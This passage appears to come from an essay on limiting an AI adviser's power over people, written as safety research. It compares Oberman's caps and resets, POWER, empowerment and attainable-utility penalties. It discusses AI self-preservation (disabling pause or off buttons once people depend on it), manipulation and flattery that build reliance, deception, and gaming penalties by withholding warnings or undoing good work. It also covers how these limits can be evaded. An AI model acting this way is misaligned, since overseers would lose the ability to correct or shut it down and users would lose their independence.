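A developer might test an AI before release, find that people mostly ignore its advice, and conclude that it has little power. Oberman proves that such a check can't limit the loss unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last. In the example, for any ε at release and any loss short of a total one, there is a level of patience at which the AI would eventually exceed that loss. The AI's messages later change how much people follow its advice, which is what the check measured.

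As part of the proof, Oberman also shows that every message satisfies a rule against moving a person's behaviour by more than the current ε. This is true by definition, since ε is the furthest that a message can move behaviour. A rule with a fixed limit could exclude some messages.

An *exogenous cap* keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. A government could impose a cap of 0.3 on an AI by randomly picking seven in ten of a minister's decisions and having him make those without the AI. A cap limits how much of the person's guarantee the AI can take away from now on. Under a cap of 0.3, the man with the piano could always count on 0.7 a day. He would still have to expect flattery, because the AI benefits from building his reliance until it reaches the cap.

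A cap doesn't undo what has already happened. Suppose an AI recommends every year that a town council cut down an ancient wood, and a cap keeps the council's chance of agreeing at 5 per cent. Even if the cap works as intended every year, there is a 92 per cent chance that the wood will be gone after 50 years. Oberman's proof uses an example with the same structure, in which a bad state is impossible to leave.

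A *periodic reset* returns ε to a starting level after a set number of rounds. As the 15-round sessions show, a short enough period removes the AI's reason to build reliance. But a reset doesn't limit how much influence the AI could gain within a session, which may be a lot if the person is trusting from the start or rapport builds quickly. It wouldn't save the wood either, since the AI could recommend felling it in every session.

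Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but some of the memory that matters is the person's. Deleting an AI's record of its conversations with the driver doesn't restore her habit of checking directions. The wipe may still remove the incentive if the AI gains nothing from later sessions, because her reliance would then be of no use to it once the current session ends. If the AI does benefit from later sessions, the wipe may achieve little.

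Both safeguards also have drawbacks. A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset makes the AI forget things the user wanted it to remember. A cap also needs people to enforce it, and it may not stay fixed for long if the officials who limit a minister's AI rely on the same AI.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman's paper is a single-author preprint and contains no data from people. The values of α, c and η are illustrative, so the 15-message figure does not establish a safe length for a real conversation. The theorems show what follows from the paper's assumptions, several of which leave out things that matter for power over people.

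The model represents all of a person's compliance with a single number, ε. A minister may follow an AI on road repairs and ignore it on taxation, and an average of the two would describe neither accurately. The model also gives good and bad advice the same chance of being followed, so it can't represent a patient who takes every sound recommendation and refuses every dangerous one. Oberman chose this simplification to study the worst case, but it makes the model overstate an AI's power over anyone who checks its advice.

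The person also learns nothing from the advice except what to do, whereas a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman's supplement shows that someone who can use messages this way can guarantee at least as much as someone who can't. Whether their guarantee also falls steadily as ε rises is an open question.

The model also treats what the person wants as fixed, so it misses the power to shape wants, which concerned Lukes and which Oberman leaves for future work. It treats the default as fixed too, although skills decline with disuse. If the driver can no longer find her way alone after a year of directions, neither a cap nor a reset will restore that ability.

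### Turner's POWER

The theorem Hendrycks and Mazeika relied on, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a measure called POWER. POWER is the total reward an AI could get from a given state if it acted as well as possible, averaged over an assumed distribution of goals. An AI with many useful options scores highly because it could do well whichever of those goals it had.

The calculation treats people as part of the AI's surroundings, so a clerk who will pay any invoice counts the same as a machine that will. POWER therefore includes influence over the courier, the clerk, the follower and the minister, whether the AI paid them, lied to them or convinced them. This is an advantage for measuring capacity, because the method of influence often makes little difference to what the AI can get done.

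Oberman objects that POWER also counts luck. A state in which the AI gets reward whatever it does has high POWER, even though the AI controls nothing. In the airport example, 700 people would campaign against the airport even if the AI had never existed. If more goals in the assumed distribution favour stopping the airport than building it, these campaigners raise the AI's POWER, though it can't redirect any of them. If the distribution weights the two sides equally, the campaigners' help with one set of goals cancels out their hindrance to the other. A developer could therefore change the AI's score just by choosing a different distribution.

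*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) raises a separate problem with the theorems. An agent may not pursue something even if it would serve the agent's goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI's high POWER over a minister would show that the minister's obedience could serve many goals, but not that the AI would try to obtain or use it. This is a good reason not to predict a takeover from the theorems alone, but it matters less for a limit on what an AI could do.

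### Empowerment

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into the future state of the world. Engineers call this channel capacity and measure it in bits. An AI that can always get a clerk to make whichever of eight payments it chooses has 3 bits of empowerment through her, because three yes-or-no choices pick out one of eight options. If she ignores the AI, its empowerment through her is zero.

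Partial obedience gives an AI disproportionately little empowerment. Suppose an AI can recommend the bridge or the tunnel, and the driver takes the bridge unless she follows a recommendation to take the tunnel. If she always follows the advice, the AI has 1 bit of empowerment. If she follows tunnel recommendations only half the time, it has about 0.32 bits, because a trip across the bridge is then only weak evidence of what the AI recommended.

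Of the formal measures, empowerment is the closest to the test of changing an AI's instructions and seeing whether people's actions change to match. It needs no assumed distribution of goals, and it excludes luck. The 700 campaigners' decision to campaign adds nothing to the AI's empowerment, because they would campaign whatever message it sent.

But empowerment doesn't reflect whether the AI knows which message leads to which result. The agent that attacked Shambaugh could probably have provoked different blog posts by making different accusations, and those differences would count as empowerment even if the agent couldn't have predicted or used any of the posts. Like Oberman's measure, empowerment also ignores the stakes. Choosing which of eight fonts a clerk uses counts as 3 bits, the same as choosing which of eight people gets paid. Oberman rejects empowerment as a measure of what a person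 has lost for a related reason, which is that bits don't measure whether the person can still get what they value.

### Counting the goals people can reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want AI systems to increase human power, so they measure the person's power rather than the AI's. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, power is roughly the number of goals a person could reach if they wanted to. They estimate the probability that the person would reach each possible goal, square the probabilities, add the squares and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who could certainly reach either of two goals has 1 bit. Squaring gives more weight to goals the person is likely to reach, so four goals with a 50 per cent chance each are worth 0 bits.

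A useful adviser makes people more powerful on this measure. Suppose a minister has four possible goals, with a 50 per cent chance of reaching each one on his own and a 90 per cent chance with an AI's help. The AI raises his power from 0 bits to about 1.7. If he follows its advice on everything, his power would at the same time fall on Oberman's measure, because he could guarantee very little if the advice were bad.

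The two measures disagree because Heitzig and Potham use what the AI is expected to do, while Oberman uses the worst it could do. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper does use a worst case when modelling how people plan. The AI assumes that people prepare for the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid, which gives it a reason to make promises. The final score still depends on the AI's expected behaviour. That makes sense if the behaviour is known, but a power penalty is partly a precaution against being wrong about it, so the worst case is more relevant for that purpose.

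The successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggests a compromise in which designers could discourage dependence by making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even start reducing human power. Suppose the minister's AI assumes a 5 per cent chance of failing. If he has kept his staff, he would still have a 50 per cent chance of reaching each goal after a failure, and his power is about 1.63 bits. If he has dismissed them, that chance would be only 10 per cent, and his power is about 1.56 bits. The AI would therefore have only a weak reason to keep his staff employed.

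The paper's formula for a whole population also accounts for people who lose power when somebody else gains it, by giving more weight to those who have least. At one setting of its inequality parameter, if eight people start with 1 bit of power each, no gain to seven of them could make up for reducing the eighth to 0. An AI that made a minister more effective by taking away citizens' choices would therefore lower the total, provided it modelled those citizens correctly.

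#### What this measure misses

The score covers goals a person might have, so it doesn't depend on the goals they do have. If an AI persuades the minister to want a motorway instead of a hospital, his score stays the same as long as he could still get the hospital if he wanted it. This is deliberate, since people's real goals change and are hard to identify. An AI could therefore change what he wants without lowering its score.

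The AI might even gain by deceiving people about one another. The 2026 paper describes situations where everyone would do better by cooperating, but accurate beliefs about others would stop them. Fishermen who expect their rivals to overfish will probably overfish too. An AI that falsely told each of them that the others had agreed to hold back might save the fish and so increase everyone's power. One remedy the paper suggests is to penalise the AI for any gap between how people believe others will behave and how the AI expects them to behave.

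People's dependence on an AI can also give it a reason to keep itself running. In one of the paper's simple models, the AI usually leaves its pause button working unless people would lose too much power without its help. It usually disables a button that would destroy it. If a minister could no longer work without the AI, it would therefore have more reason to stop him from pausing it.

### Keeping the ability to shut the system down

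*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) focuses on whether people can shut an AI down. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them to avoid correction. Carey and Everitt define a narrower property, *shutdown instructability*. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. When a user wants to stop, the chatbot could open a new window and carry on, or shape the conversation so that she never asks it to stop.

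An AI with this property must be *obedient*, which means it shuts down whenever the person tells it to. It must also ensure that the person is *vigilant*, which means they ask for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse for them. And it must be *cautious*, which means shutting it down never leaves the person below an acceptable level of welfare. An AI that wasn't cautious could keep itself running by becoming indispensable.

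This is a pass-or-fail test of one decision, so it doesn't measure how much power an AI has. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an AI could pass while manipulating people's moods, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it did enough good. For example, it might cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power.

In the minister case, the AI could pass the test of vigilance even if the minister reads nothing, because if all its recommendations are sound, there may never be a moment when shutting it down would be better. The caution condition is more revealing. If he has dismissed his staff and can't run the department alone, shutting the AI down might leave him badly off, and the AI would fail that condition.

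The test would be difficult to apply exactly, because both vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person. Carey and Everitt point out that developers who fully knew what was good for the person could build an AI to pursue it, and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or favouring actions whose effects are small and reversible.

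### Acting freely

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose that an AI's overriding objective should be to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control it. Harms calls such a person the *principal*, and has defined a corrigible AI as one that empowers the principal to "freely fix flaws" in its structure, thoughts and actions. The word "freely" excludes an AI that controls the principal, openly or in secret. If a minister's AI had talked him out of ever wanting to switch it off, it would not meet this definition, even if he could still do so at any time.

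Harms goes further than Carey and Everitt by requiring that the principal be free in everything that bears on correcting the AI, not only in deciding whether to shut it down. He uses "manipulation" broadly, almost as a synonym for disempowerment. It covers lies, physical obstruction and true statements that distract the principal from something they would otherwise have thought about. It can also cover getting people to do what is good for them, so an AI that tricked the minister into signing only sound recommendations would still be manipulating him.

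Harms also describes a harder case, in which an AI gives a person only relevant facts and can predict exactly what they will decide. He doesn't settle whether that counts as manipulation. Much of what a good adviser does fits this description, so a measure based on the principal's freedom couldn't be applied to the patient or the minister until someone answered that question.

Harms has sketched a scoring rule for a simple shutdown problem. The AI gets 50 points if its principal can give commands that reflect their preferences, gets 100 points for following those commands, and loses 200 for manipulating the principal. With these numbers, manipulation always leaves the AI with a lower score, whatever task the principal has set. But Harms acknowledges that the rule relies on a concept of manipulation that is hard to define in the real world. If an AI's concept covered only lies, for example,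 it could steer the minister with carefully chosen facts and lose no points. Harms also acknowledges that there is still no satisfactory formal measure of corrigibility.

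## Which influence a limit on an AI's power should count

Developers who want to limit an AI's power have to act before there is a perfect formula, but they can choose a rule about which of people's acts to include in P and estimate the amounts as well as they can. At least five rules are plausible.

### Five rules

The *direct-action rule* counts only what the AI does itself, such as spending money from an account it controls. An auditor could apply it by reading the AI's logs, without guessing what anybody thought or would otherwise have done. The rule also never penalises an AI for giving good advice.

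The *innocent-agent rule* also counts toward the AI's power the acts of people who don't know what they are helping with or can't understand it. Such people are no check on the AI. The rule is also fairly easy to apply if an auditor can compare what the AI told each person with what it was planning.

The *improper-influence rule* also counts acts that the AI obtains through manipulation or undue influence. Of the five rules, this one probably comes closest to what people dislike about being influenced. Honest advice and argument don't count toward the limit, so the AI has a reason to prefer them to methods that do.

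The *difference rule* counts everything people do that departs from the default, however the AI brought it about. The rule doesn't require a definition of manipulation, and the AI can't get around it by finding a method its designers forgot to forbid.

The *steering rule* counts an act only if the person would reliably have done something else had the AI's aim been different. The AI's methods make no difference. The rule fits a condition that Oberman sets for any measure of an adviser's power. The measure should be zero when the AI's messages have no effect, and it should equal the power of an AI that acts directly when the person always complies.

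### The rules applied to the five cases

| Case | Direct action | Innocent agent | Improper influence | Difference | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | The fee, but not the delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for any job he would accept |
| Clerk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if such lies work reliably |
| Patient | No | No | No | Yes, if the advice changed the choice | Only if the patient would accept bad advice |
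| Follower | No | No | No | Only if he would not have campaigned anyway | Only if he would follow a change of aim |
| Minister | No | No, if he knows what he is signing | Probably, for unusual decisions | Only the decisions that the AI changed | Yes |

A rule can count the courier's delivery and still give it very little weight. This answers some people who will think it absurd to count him, since anyone with the money could hire him. The delivery would deserve more weight if the AI could hire 10,000 couriers on the same morning.

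The clerk counts as an innocent agent, even though she knows the amount and the account, because she would not pay without the false reason. If she would have paid anyway, her ignorance of the AI's purpose would matter much less.

The difference rule penalises the AI for giving the patient help the patient asked for, and it treats a patient who checks all advice like one who checks none. A defender of the rule could say that counting the influence is safer because nobody knows whether the patient would have refused bad advice. That uncertainty is a good reason to test patients, but it doesn't justify treating them all alike.

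The follower and the minister are harder cases. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a post about AI systems that learn what people want, helps to separate them. It describes how an AI could turn a person into either a fanatic for one particular cause or a yes-man who agrees to whatever the AI suggests. An AI with a different aim would produce a different fanatic, but the same yes-man would suit an AI with almost any aim. A test of whether people's values depend on the AI's aim would therefore detect the fanatic but not the yes-man.

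The steering rule can also make the opposite mistake and miss influence that should count. A fanatical follower won't change sides when the AI does, so he looks independent if developers change only the AI's present aim. They also need to ask what he would believe if the AI had had a different aim from the time he first met it. His campaigning counts as the AI's power if the AI gave him his views and could have given him others, but not if he already held those views when he met it.

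The minister is a yes-man, and the steering rule counts the AI's influence over him because the rule is based on what he signs. With the figures used earlier, the difference rule would count the 20 decisions that the AI changed, and the steering rule would count the 190 that the AI could have determined. The innocent-agent rule would count none of them if he read the orders. If he has stopped reading them, he may know as little about an order as the courier knows about the parcel, and could reasonably be counted as unknowing.

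### A thousand users or one official

In this hypothetical example, an AI advises 1,000 people on their own, different goals, such as learning Spanish or selling a boat. The advice moves each person 2 percentage points towards their goal. The AI also advises an official who would keep a hospital open without advice, but who follows its recommendation 90 per cent of the time, whether that is to keep the hospital open or close it.

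If we count the people moved, the total is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 for the users and 0.9 for the official, so the users seem to matter about 22 times as much.

That ranking ignores the stakes, since selling a boat affects far fewer people than closing a hospital. It also ignores who chose the goals. The 20 changes serve goals the users already had. If the users reject advice that doesn't serve those goals, an AI with a different aim couldn't steer them toward that aim, but the official would follow the AI's advice even if it didn't serve the official's goals.

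One possible correction is to square each probability before adding, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does with the goals a person can reach. The users would then score 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 and the official 0.9² = 0.81. The official now scores higher, but the users' score would still be 0.4 if the AI could direct all 1,000 shifts toward one outcome.

Suppose the 1,000 users are voting on whether their town should sell its waterworks, and the sale needs 501 votes. Each user independently has an even chance of voting for it. Without the AI, the sale has about a 49 per cent chance of passing. If the AI raises each user's chance of voting for the sale by 2 points, the sale's chance of passing rises to about 89 per cent. If the AI lowers each user's chance by 2 points, the sale's chance falls to about 10 per cent. The number of people moved is still 20, but the AI can change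 the probability of a sale by 79 points, nearly as much as the 90 points it controls through the official.

These shifts matter so much only because the vote is close. If each voter had a 40 per cent chance of supporting the sale, raising that chance by 2 points would still leave the sale with almost no chance of passing. Real voters also influence one another, so the result would be less predictable than this calculation suggests.

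A limit should therefore count an AI's influence over outcomes rather than the number of people it influences. Developers also need to know whether an AI that now helps people with separate goals could steer them all toward the same outcome. They could find out by having a test version recommend the same harmless thing, such as a particular soup, to a few thousand volunteers.

### Attainable utility preservation

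Researchers have already built penalties on what an AI could achieve. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed one called *attainable utility preservation* to prevent harmful side effects when designers give an AI the wrong reward. For example, a factory robot might break expensive equipment because nobody told it not to.

Designers give the AI some extra goals besides its task, which can be random. Before each action, the AI estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing at that step. The penalty adds up the differences:

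penalty = sum of |value after acting − value after doing nothing|

The AI then maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty ÷ scale. The scale can be the total value of the extra goals if the AI does nothing. Suppose there are three extra goals, each worth 10 if the AI does nothing, and an action raises one of them to 15. The penalty is 5 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty lowers the AI's score by about 0.11 points.

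Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the AI had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. A version that planned several steps ahead avoided the side effects in all five worlds, while an ordinary learning system caused them in three. Five random goals were enough to make the AI cautious.

#### Whether it counts obedience

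In principle, the penalty covers a person's new willingness to obey. If a minister becomes more obedient, the AI could achieve more of its extra goals through him, so the action that made him more obedient incurs a penalty, whether it was flattery or excellent advice.

The formula also penalises decreases, so the AI would lose points for encouraging him to think for himself. Turner and colleagues penalised increases as well as decreases because they wanted to penalise an AI for avoiding shutdown, which increases what it can achieve. Penalising only increases would make more sense for a limit on power.

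A larger problem is that the original formula could leave out most of the minister's obedience. It assumes that after one step of doing nothing, the AI would pursue each extra goal as well as it could, including by winning him over. Suppose one message would win him over, and his obedience would then be worth 1 point a step. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, sending the message now is worth about 249 points and sending it one step later about 248, so the penalty before scaling is only the difference, about 1 point.

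Turner and colleagues found this problem with an off switch. An AI that disabled the switch incurred a penalty of just 1, because it could have done so at the next step anyway. They fixed this by comparing the two courses several steps later, when an AI that did nothing would already have been shut down. That wouldn't help much with the minister, because the AI could still persuade him at that point.

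One could reply that an AI which can win him over whenever it likes already has the power, so nothing has changed. I find that description hard to dispute, but it shows why a limit can't rely on a penalty for *changes* in power, since the penalty would never apply to power the AI had from the start.

#### Later work

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine how patterns of cells change. With a single random extra goal, the AI completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. This is an encouraging sign that the method can scale, but neither set of experiments tested an AI's ability to persuade people.

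*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* finds that the penalty counts a helper the AI fully controls but can miss one it has set free. This suggests that the penalty would count an obedient minister more reliably than an independent follower. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the penalty but replace the extra goals with scores from overseers, and adjust λ as failures occur.

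### Chains of people and small influences

Suppose an AI persuades an adviser, who persuades a minister, who tells an official to cancel a grant. The direct-action rule counts none of this influence. The innocent-agent rule doesn't count it either if all three people understand the decision. Under the improper-influence rule, the result may depend on who misbehaved. If the AI argued honestly and the adviser then lied to the minister, somebody has to decide whether the AI obtained the cancellation improperly.

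The difference rule may count three people for one grant, while the steering rule can count the grant once. If each person passes on the AI's aim 90 per cent of the time, the AI can determine what happens to the grant about 73 per cent of the time. But an auditor would have to know about every link, including conversations missing from the AI's logs, such as what the adviser said to the minister over lunch.

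A limit can also fail to count small influences that add up. Exempting any effect below 5 percentage points on one person would have excluded every voter in the waterworks example, though a developer might sensibly choose that exemption because so many things have effects that small. The steering rule avoids this problem only if developers apply it to the result of the vote and add up the influence of every copy of the AI that talks to voters. The improper-influence rule would not count any of the campaign's influence if the advice was honest.

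### Supporters who volunteer

An AI can gain power without doing anything to get it. Suppose 500 strangers sincerely announce that they will do whatever it says. The direct-action, innocent-agent and improper-influence rules would count none of this influence. The difference rule would count none until the strangers did something because of the AI. The steering rule would count the influence immediately if the rule measured what the AI could get them to do.

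The steering rule counts the power correctly, but it creates an awkward incentive. The AI could lower P only by putting its supporters off, perhaps by giving them bad advice. Its opponents could raise P by sending it more supporters. A developer could avoid this by recording all 500 in the measure but penalising the AI only for power that it sought or used. The developer would then have to deal with the rest another way, such as by restricting the AI's contact with them.

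### An AI that keeps quiet

Any penalty on influence may give an AI a reason to withhold useful advice. Suppose warning a patient about a dangerous drug combination earns 1 point and raises P by 0.2. If λ is 6, the penalty is 1.2, so the AI scores higher by saying nothing.

Under the difference rule, an AI would face this choice whenever somebody might listen to it. The steering rule needn't penalise a warning that the patient checks, but it does penalise the trust that good warnings build. Turner and colleagues' experiments contain a simple version of the problem. When λ was greater than 1, the AI never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode, after which the AI could no longer achieve the extra goals.

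An AI can also steer people by staying silent. If it favours one drug company, it may keep quiet about a rival's safer drug. The difference rule scores this silence as zero, since the patient does what they would have done without the AI. The steering rule can count it, because an AI with a different aim would have mentioned the drug.

Oberman's index of what a person has lost to an adviser subtracts a credit for advice that helps. A similar credit in P would encourage the AI to speak, but it would also hide the power of the minister's adviser, whose recommendations have all been sound. It is better to reward good advice in R, the AI's reward for its task, and leave P as a measure of power.

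Raising λ to deter evasion can make things worse. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems in which the more successful types spread. If the penalty for ignoring people's interests is too small, systems that ignore them do best. If it is too large, systems that only appear compliant, or escape human control, do best, because evaluators sometimes penalise genuinely compliant systems by mistake. In the paper's numerical example, genuinely compliant systems do best only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56 on the model's scale. Those numbers are weak evidence about real systems, but a rule that often penalised honest advisers for influence they didn't have would create the same kind of pressure.

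### Disputes about the default

The difference rule requires an estimate of what people would have done without the AI. A developer facing a penalty has an obvious reason to say people would have done the same thing.

An experiment may not settle the matter. Suppose researchers split the 1,000 users into two groups of 500 and give only one group the AI. If about half of each group would otherwise take some action, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6 percentage points, so the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish a 2-point effect from chance. They would need about 4,800 people in each group just to reduce the margin of error to 2 points.

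People can also disagree about which default to use, even with perfect data. Turner and colleagues compare three baselines, which correspond to different questions about the minister:

- *Starting state*: what was he doing before the AI arrived? This charges the AI for changes it had nothing to do with, such as a new policy after an election.
- *Inaction*: what would he be doing if the AI had never advised him? This takes in influence that builds up over a year, but someone has to imagine the whole year without the AI.
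- *Stepwise inaction*: what would he do if the AI gave no advice now? This is easier to estimate, but it treats any dependence he has already developed as part of the default.

The inaction baseline can also give an AI a reason to undo good work. In one of the grid worlds, an AI earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Some versions of the AI then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken had they done nothing. An AI adviser under a similar penalty might persuade a minister to fund a vaccination programme, collect its reward, and then persuade him to cancel the programme.

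Researchers can test the steering rule by changing the AI's aim, so they don't need to know what people would do without an AI. They would still need a large sample to detect small effects.

The steering rule is the best of the five for measuring power, because it can count a sincere follower or a contented minister without counting everyone the AI helps. The other rules are still useful for narrower jobs. Developers can use the direct-action rule to set permissions, and the innocent-agent and improper-influence rules to forbid particular conduct. But the steering rule often gives only a rough estimate, so a practical limit shouldn't depend on knowing P exactly.

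### Allowances

An *allowance* is an amount of power that an AI may have without penalty. If the allowance is A, the developer replaces λP with λ × max(0, P − A). With an allowance of 0.3, the AI could warn the patient about the drugs without penalty, because the warning raises P only to 0.2. The allowance also makes the developer's job easier, since deciding whether P is above or below 0.3 doesn't require an exact value.

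One way to set A would be to have other models predict how much power a task needs, as Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest. An assistant that books train tickets hardly needs to influence anyone. One that directs an evacuation during a flood needs thousands of people to follow its instructions at once, but its allowance could fall again after the flood.

An AI might stay just below its allowance on each of 50 tasks and still have a lot of power overall, so related tasks and copies of the AI should share one allowance. The AI also shouldn't help set its own allowance. Hendrycks and Mazeika list *separation of duties* among the principles of safe design, meaning that no single agent should be able to control or misuse a system alone. An official who relies on the AI's advice to set its allowance doesn't provide this separation.

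### Burdens of proof

When nobody can tell whether an AI steered a decision, the limit needs a rule for whether to count it. The rule should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a real case of steering would be nine times as bad as penalising the AI wrongly, it makes sense to count the decision whenever the probability of steering is above 10 per cent. That threshold might suit an order that abolishes an audit team. For somebody's choice of restaurant, wrongly discouraging advice might be the worse mistake, and the threshold could be 90 per cent.

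For important decisions, the burden of proof should usually fall on the developer, who has the AI's records and can run experiments that outsiders can't. But the developer must be able to meet it. Nobody can prove what a minister would have done in 200 cases without the AI, and a developer who had to prove this might stop serving governments. It would be better to require evidence that the minister rejects most unsound recommendations when he doesn't know he is being tested. Someone other than the developer should choose the test cases, since a developer could pick errors so obvious that anyone would reject them.

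### Limits set at deployment

A government can also limit an AI's influence before the AI gives any advice. It could restrict the AI to certain subjects, keep it away from decisions about its own budget and oversight, or impose caps and resets. None of these measures requires a running count of the AI's power. Oberman argues for putting caps and resets in place at deployment because neither can undo what an adviser has already changed.

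Oberman's guarantees apply to only one relationship at a time, though. Suppose 20 ministers use the same AI, each with a cap that stops them from following it more than 30 per cent of the time. Any one of them has the authority to approve a certain contract, but none would do so unaided. If the AI recommends the contract to all 20 and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will sign is above 99.9 per cent.

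If the contract instead needed the signatures of two particular ministers, the AI would succeed only 9 per cent of the time. A government can therefore reduce an AI's power by changing who has to agree to a decision, even if it can't measure how far any one minister depends on the AI. This works only if the two ministers decide independently. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, the chance returns to 30 per cent.
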